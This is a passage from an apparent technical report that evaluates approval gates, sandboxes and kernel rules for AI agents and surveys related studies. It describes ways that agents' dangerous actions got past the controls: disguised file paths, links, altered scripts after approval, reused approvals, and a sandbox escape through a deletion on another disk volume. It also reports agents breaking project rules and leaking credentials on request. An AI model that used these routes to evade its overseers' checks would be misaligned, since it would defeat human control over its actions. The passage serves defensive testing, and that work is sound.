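|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether the agent can still do its job |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 | Whether the system stops obvious harm, such as deleting protected files |
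| Disguised dangerous actions | 122 | Whether it recognizes the same harm in another form |
| Altered scripts and misused approvals | 31 | Whether an approval covers only what the reviewer approved |
| Faults, such as a missing policy | 32 | Whether it refuses when something is broken |

Jing ran eight variants of the system. The main result covers 117 of the 122 disguised actions, because the computer would have rejected the other five as invalid commands.

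| Arrangement | Attacks permitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| A gate that matches command text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| The full gate, which also accepts typed requests | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| The full gate and an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

The full gate differs from the text-matching gate in several ways, including how it handles faults and keeps its log, so the results don't show which difference mattered. The last step isolates the effect of the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the full gate had let through. These included unusual ways of writing a protected location, links that led elsewhere, and file access through a programming language instead of an ordinary command.

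Another variant accepted only typed requests. It permitted 4 of the 18 attacks in that form, though 18 cases are too few for a reliable rate. The other 99 attacks were command text, which it doesn't accept. A refund gate that takes only an order number and an amount would also exclude disguised commands.

The system did less well on openly dangerous actions. Even with the sandbox, it permitted 23.0% of them, compared with 31.1% for the text-matching gate. All these rates count "ask" as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own requests. A careful human reviewer would have stopped some of these actions.

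### The sandbox switched on and off

The 7.7% is partly a prediction. For the full benchmark, Jing used a model of how the sandbox should behave, and then ran 94 of the disguised commands on the real one. Of these, 66 produced a usable test, and five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect. This similar rate does not confirm the 7.7%, because the model had not predicted any of those five and predicted a rate of only 3.0% for the same 66 commands.

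Running the same commands with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, turning the sandbox on changed the outcome from executed to refused, never the reverse. The switch also controlled an approval step that refuses requests when nobody answers, but that step accounted for only four refusals in the original run, so it can't explain most of the difference.

In the test's first attempt at direct execution without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the change. Jing then restored the file and repeated the run without six commands that could still have reached the live system.

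Of the five commands that had an effect despite the sandbox, three deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows deletions. The result for a fourth was unreliable because the agent had created its own scratch files. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file outside the workspace without producing an error. The sandbox blocked all writes outside the workspace, but it blocked deletions there only on the workspace's own disk volume. Operators who test a sandbox should therefore try both writes and deletions on every volume.

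### Ordinary work that the system refused

With both the gate and the sandbox in place, the system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate itself refused none. Jing traces the refusals to a temporary area where the gate's policy allowed the agent to work but the sandbox did not let it make changes. The initial count was 11 refusals, but in five of them the sandbox model had misclassified a file read as a write.

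### Instructions in place of a gate

Jing also tested whether models could replace the gate. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. The table uses each model's majority answer for each case.

| | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
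| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Gate and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The models and the gate were tested on different samples, so the exact gap between their results means little. "Ask" again counts as permission, which makes the models look worse than they would with an attentive reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused outright but asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers across all the cases. The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

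### Four defects that only testing found

Design review had missed four defects in Jing's system. One let an agent change a script after approval. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven kinds of alteration caused the file to be deleted; after the fix, none of the altered scripts ran. Another defect let an agent reuse an approval. The log entry looked normal, so Jing found the problem only by submitting a used approval again. The system blocked 77.8% of these replays before approvals were made single-use and 100% afterward.

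The log also lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of them with two processes and 31.32% with eight. A lock that lets only one process write at a time eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A shop that counts refunds from such a log could exceed its daily refund cap without knowing it.

The fourth defect was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The gate recorded each failure as a refusal, so the system would have looked safer to an operator who counted only blocked attacks. The shop should therefore test its gate with valid refunds as well as fraudulent ones, and check that the money from each valid refund arrives exactly once.

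### How far Jing's numbers carry

Jing alone designed the system, wrote the test cases and analyzed the results, all on a single Windows machine. Jing finalized the cases before evaluating any version, which prevents later changes to them in the system's favor but doesn't remove blind spots that the gate and the tests share.

The rates also depend on the mix of cases. If the benchmark had contained more attacks of the kind the sandbox blocks, the 7.7% would have been lower, although the system would have been no safer. Most results record whether the system permitted an action, not whether the action did damage.

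Each attack in the benchmark starts with an action that the agent has already chosen, so the benchmark contains no complete tasks. It can't measure how often agents would choose such actions, whether they would find another route after a refusal, or whether they would finish their work. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

### Why a gate and a sandbox work better together

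None of Jing's variants had a sandbox without a gate, so the comparison can't show how well a sandbox would work alone. The gate and the sandbox failed in different cases. The gate didn't recognize some disguised file paths, but the sandbox blocked them because the operating system checks the file a command actually reaches. The sandbox allowed deletions inside the workspace, which only a rule about the particular file could have stopped.

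*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labor. It compared checks on an agent's tool calls with rules that the operating system's kernel enforces, using 190 test sequences. In 114 of these, the agent broke a project rule, such as a requirement to run tests before saving changes to the code. The tool-call checks detected 34–40% of the violations, and the kernel rules detected 77.2%. The tool-call checks missed nearly all the violations that were inside a file run by a harmless-looking command.

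On a separate benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, the kernel rules reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. Some of the remaining 28 involved harmful messages or changes inside another service, such as a database edit, which the rules didn't detect. A gate in front of that service could check the edit. The rules also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without them.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports that an approval layer for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer, stopped up to 91.5% of 47 attack scenarios when combined with the agent's existing protections. But every configuration stopped less than a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox, and the paper recommends isolation by the operating system for these cases. It leaves tests with human reviewers to future work, so the 91.5% doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

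Keeping a credential out of the agent's reach solves the narrower problem of the agent revealing it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared agents that held a credential with agents that sent requests to a broker holding it. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, the agents with direct access revealed it in every trial, and those using the broker never did. No agent in either group managed to use a credential outside its permitted scope, so the experiment doesn't show whether the broker reduces misuse.

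### Gates and completed tasks

Unlike Jing, other researchers have tested gates on whole tasks. Two of their studies used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy.

*NOMOS* reports that a rule gate cut the share of an agent's write actions that broke policy in the airline tasks from 66.3% to 2.6%. Without the gate, the rate is 36.8% if one customer confirmation may cover several changes. The gate also reduced the number of writes from 353 to 116, yet the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That increase could be due to chance, but the agent's rate of succeeding two, three or four times on the same task improved by more than chance would explain. A gate can improve completion by blocking actions such as an improper cancellation, which leaves the booking records wrong and so counts as a failed task in the benchmark. In the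 retail tasks, the gate cut the violation rate from 30.8% to 6.9% with no clear change in completion.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, also found that gates helped in the airline tasks. Four handwritten gates raised the completion rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with three times as many runs. Nearly all of the gain came from a gate on cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its refusals. A gate on baggage changes was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the benefit might be smaller on new tasks.

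Adding rule gates did not help in a set of retail tasks where the tools already refused forbidden changes. The completion rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the drop could be due to chance. A bug in the gates also blocked some corrected retries. If a shop's payment service already prevents a second refund on an order, repeating that rule in the gate adds little protection and creates another place for mistakes.

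How much legitimate work a rule gate blocks depends heavily on the rule. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate in *NOMOS* cut attack success from 46.5% to zero, while completion without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With Progent, on the same tasks and model, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks. In some other AgentDojo tasks, the *NOMOS* gate reduced completion by as much as 76 percentage points. It blocks actions on any recipient or other target that the user hasn't named, so it can stop a payment when the account number appears only in the bill.

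The count of zero successful attacks also excludes some runs in which the user lost money. In 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone already in the account's history. The benchmark didn't count these payments as successful attacks because the policy permits them and the attacker received nothing.

Using a model to check each action can take more computation and achieve less. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, each with a checking step that used the same model. The checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. Agents went on to succeed in at most 21% of the tasks where the checker had intervened. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). After three attempts, the software accepted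 the agent's last proposal anyway, so this setup doesn't provide the guarantee that a rule gate does.

### What tighter system limits cost coding agents

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much operating-system limits hinder coding agents, but not whether the limits stop attacks. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, first with full access and then with a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights.

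Every agent completed a smaller share of tasks, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least but its cost rose the most, so which model is better depends partly on the limits it will work under.

Seven tasks became impossible because the limits blocked something they required. On 50 others, the benchmark's own solution still worked, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the remaining 32, the benchmark's solution no longer worked but another one did, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore run a few known solutions in a proposed sandbox before deploying an agent, to see on which jobs the agent's success rate is likely to fall.

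The agents didn't know about the limits in advance and saw only ordinary system errors. They rarely gave up early, and many kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds.

Clearer error messages might reduce this waste. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent went on to comply after 31.4% of detected violations when kernel rules returned only a generic refusal, and after 97.7% when the refusal explained the rule and how to satisfy it. A language model judged these outcomes, and the researchers manually checked a sample.

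### Time added by the checks

Fixed checks add little time by themselves. The gate in *NOMOS* decides in about three microseconds, so most of the extra time per task probably comes from the agent's response to refusals. Defenses that call a model again are slower. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules to expected calls and uses a model only for the rest. The paper's test on 200 AgentDojo cases also included CaMeL, which calls a model repeatedly to write and revise its plan.

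| Task or operation | Control | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline customer service task | Gate in *NOMOS* | 20.1 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| The same task | A model that checks each write | 20.1 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| An AgentDojo task | *ToolFence* | 6.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| The same kind of task | CaMeL | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
| One web request | Broker by Jin and colleagues | 0.16 milliseconds | 0.31 milliseconds |

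With the kernel rules that Zheng and colleagues tested, a replayed series of agent actions took 1.9% longer and a demanding software build took at most 8.4% longer.

A fast gate can slow down as its log grows. Jing's system originally read the whole log to find a recent approval, which took 164 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 lines. Searching from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that size within a month or two.
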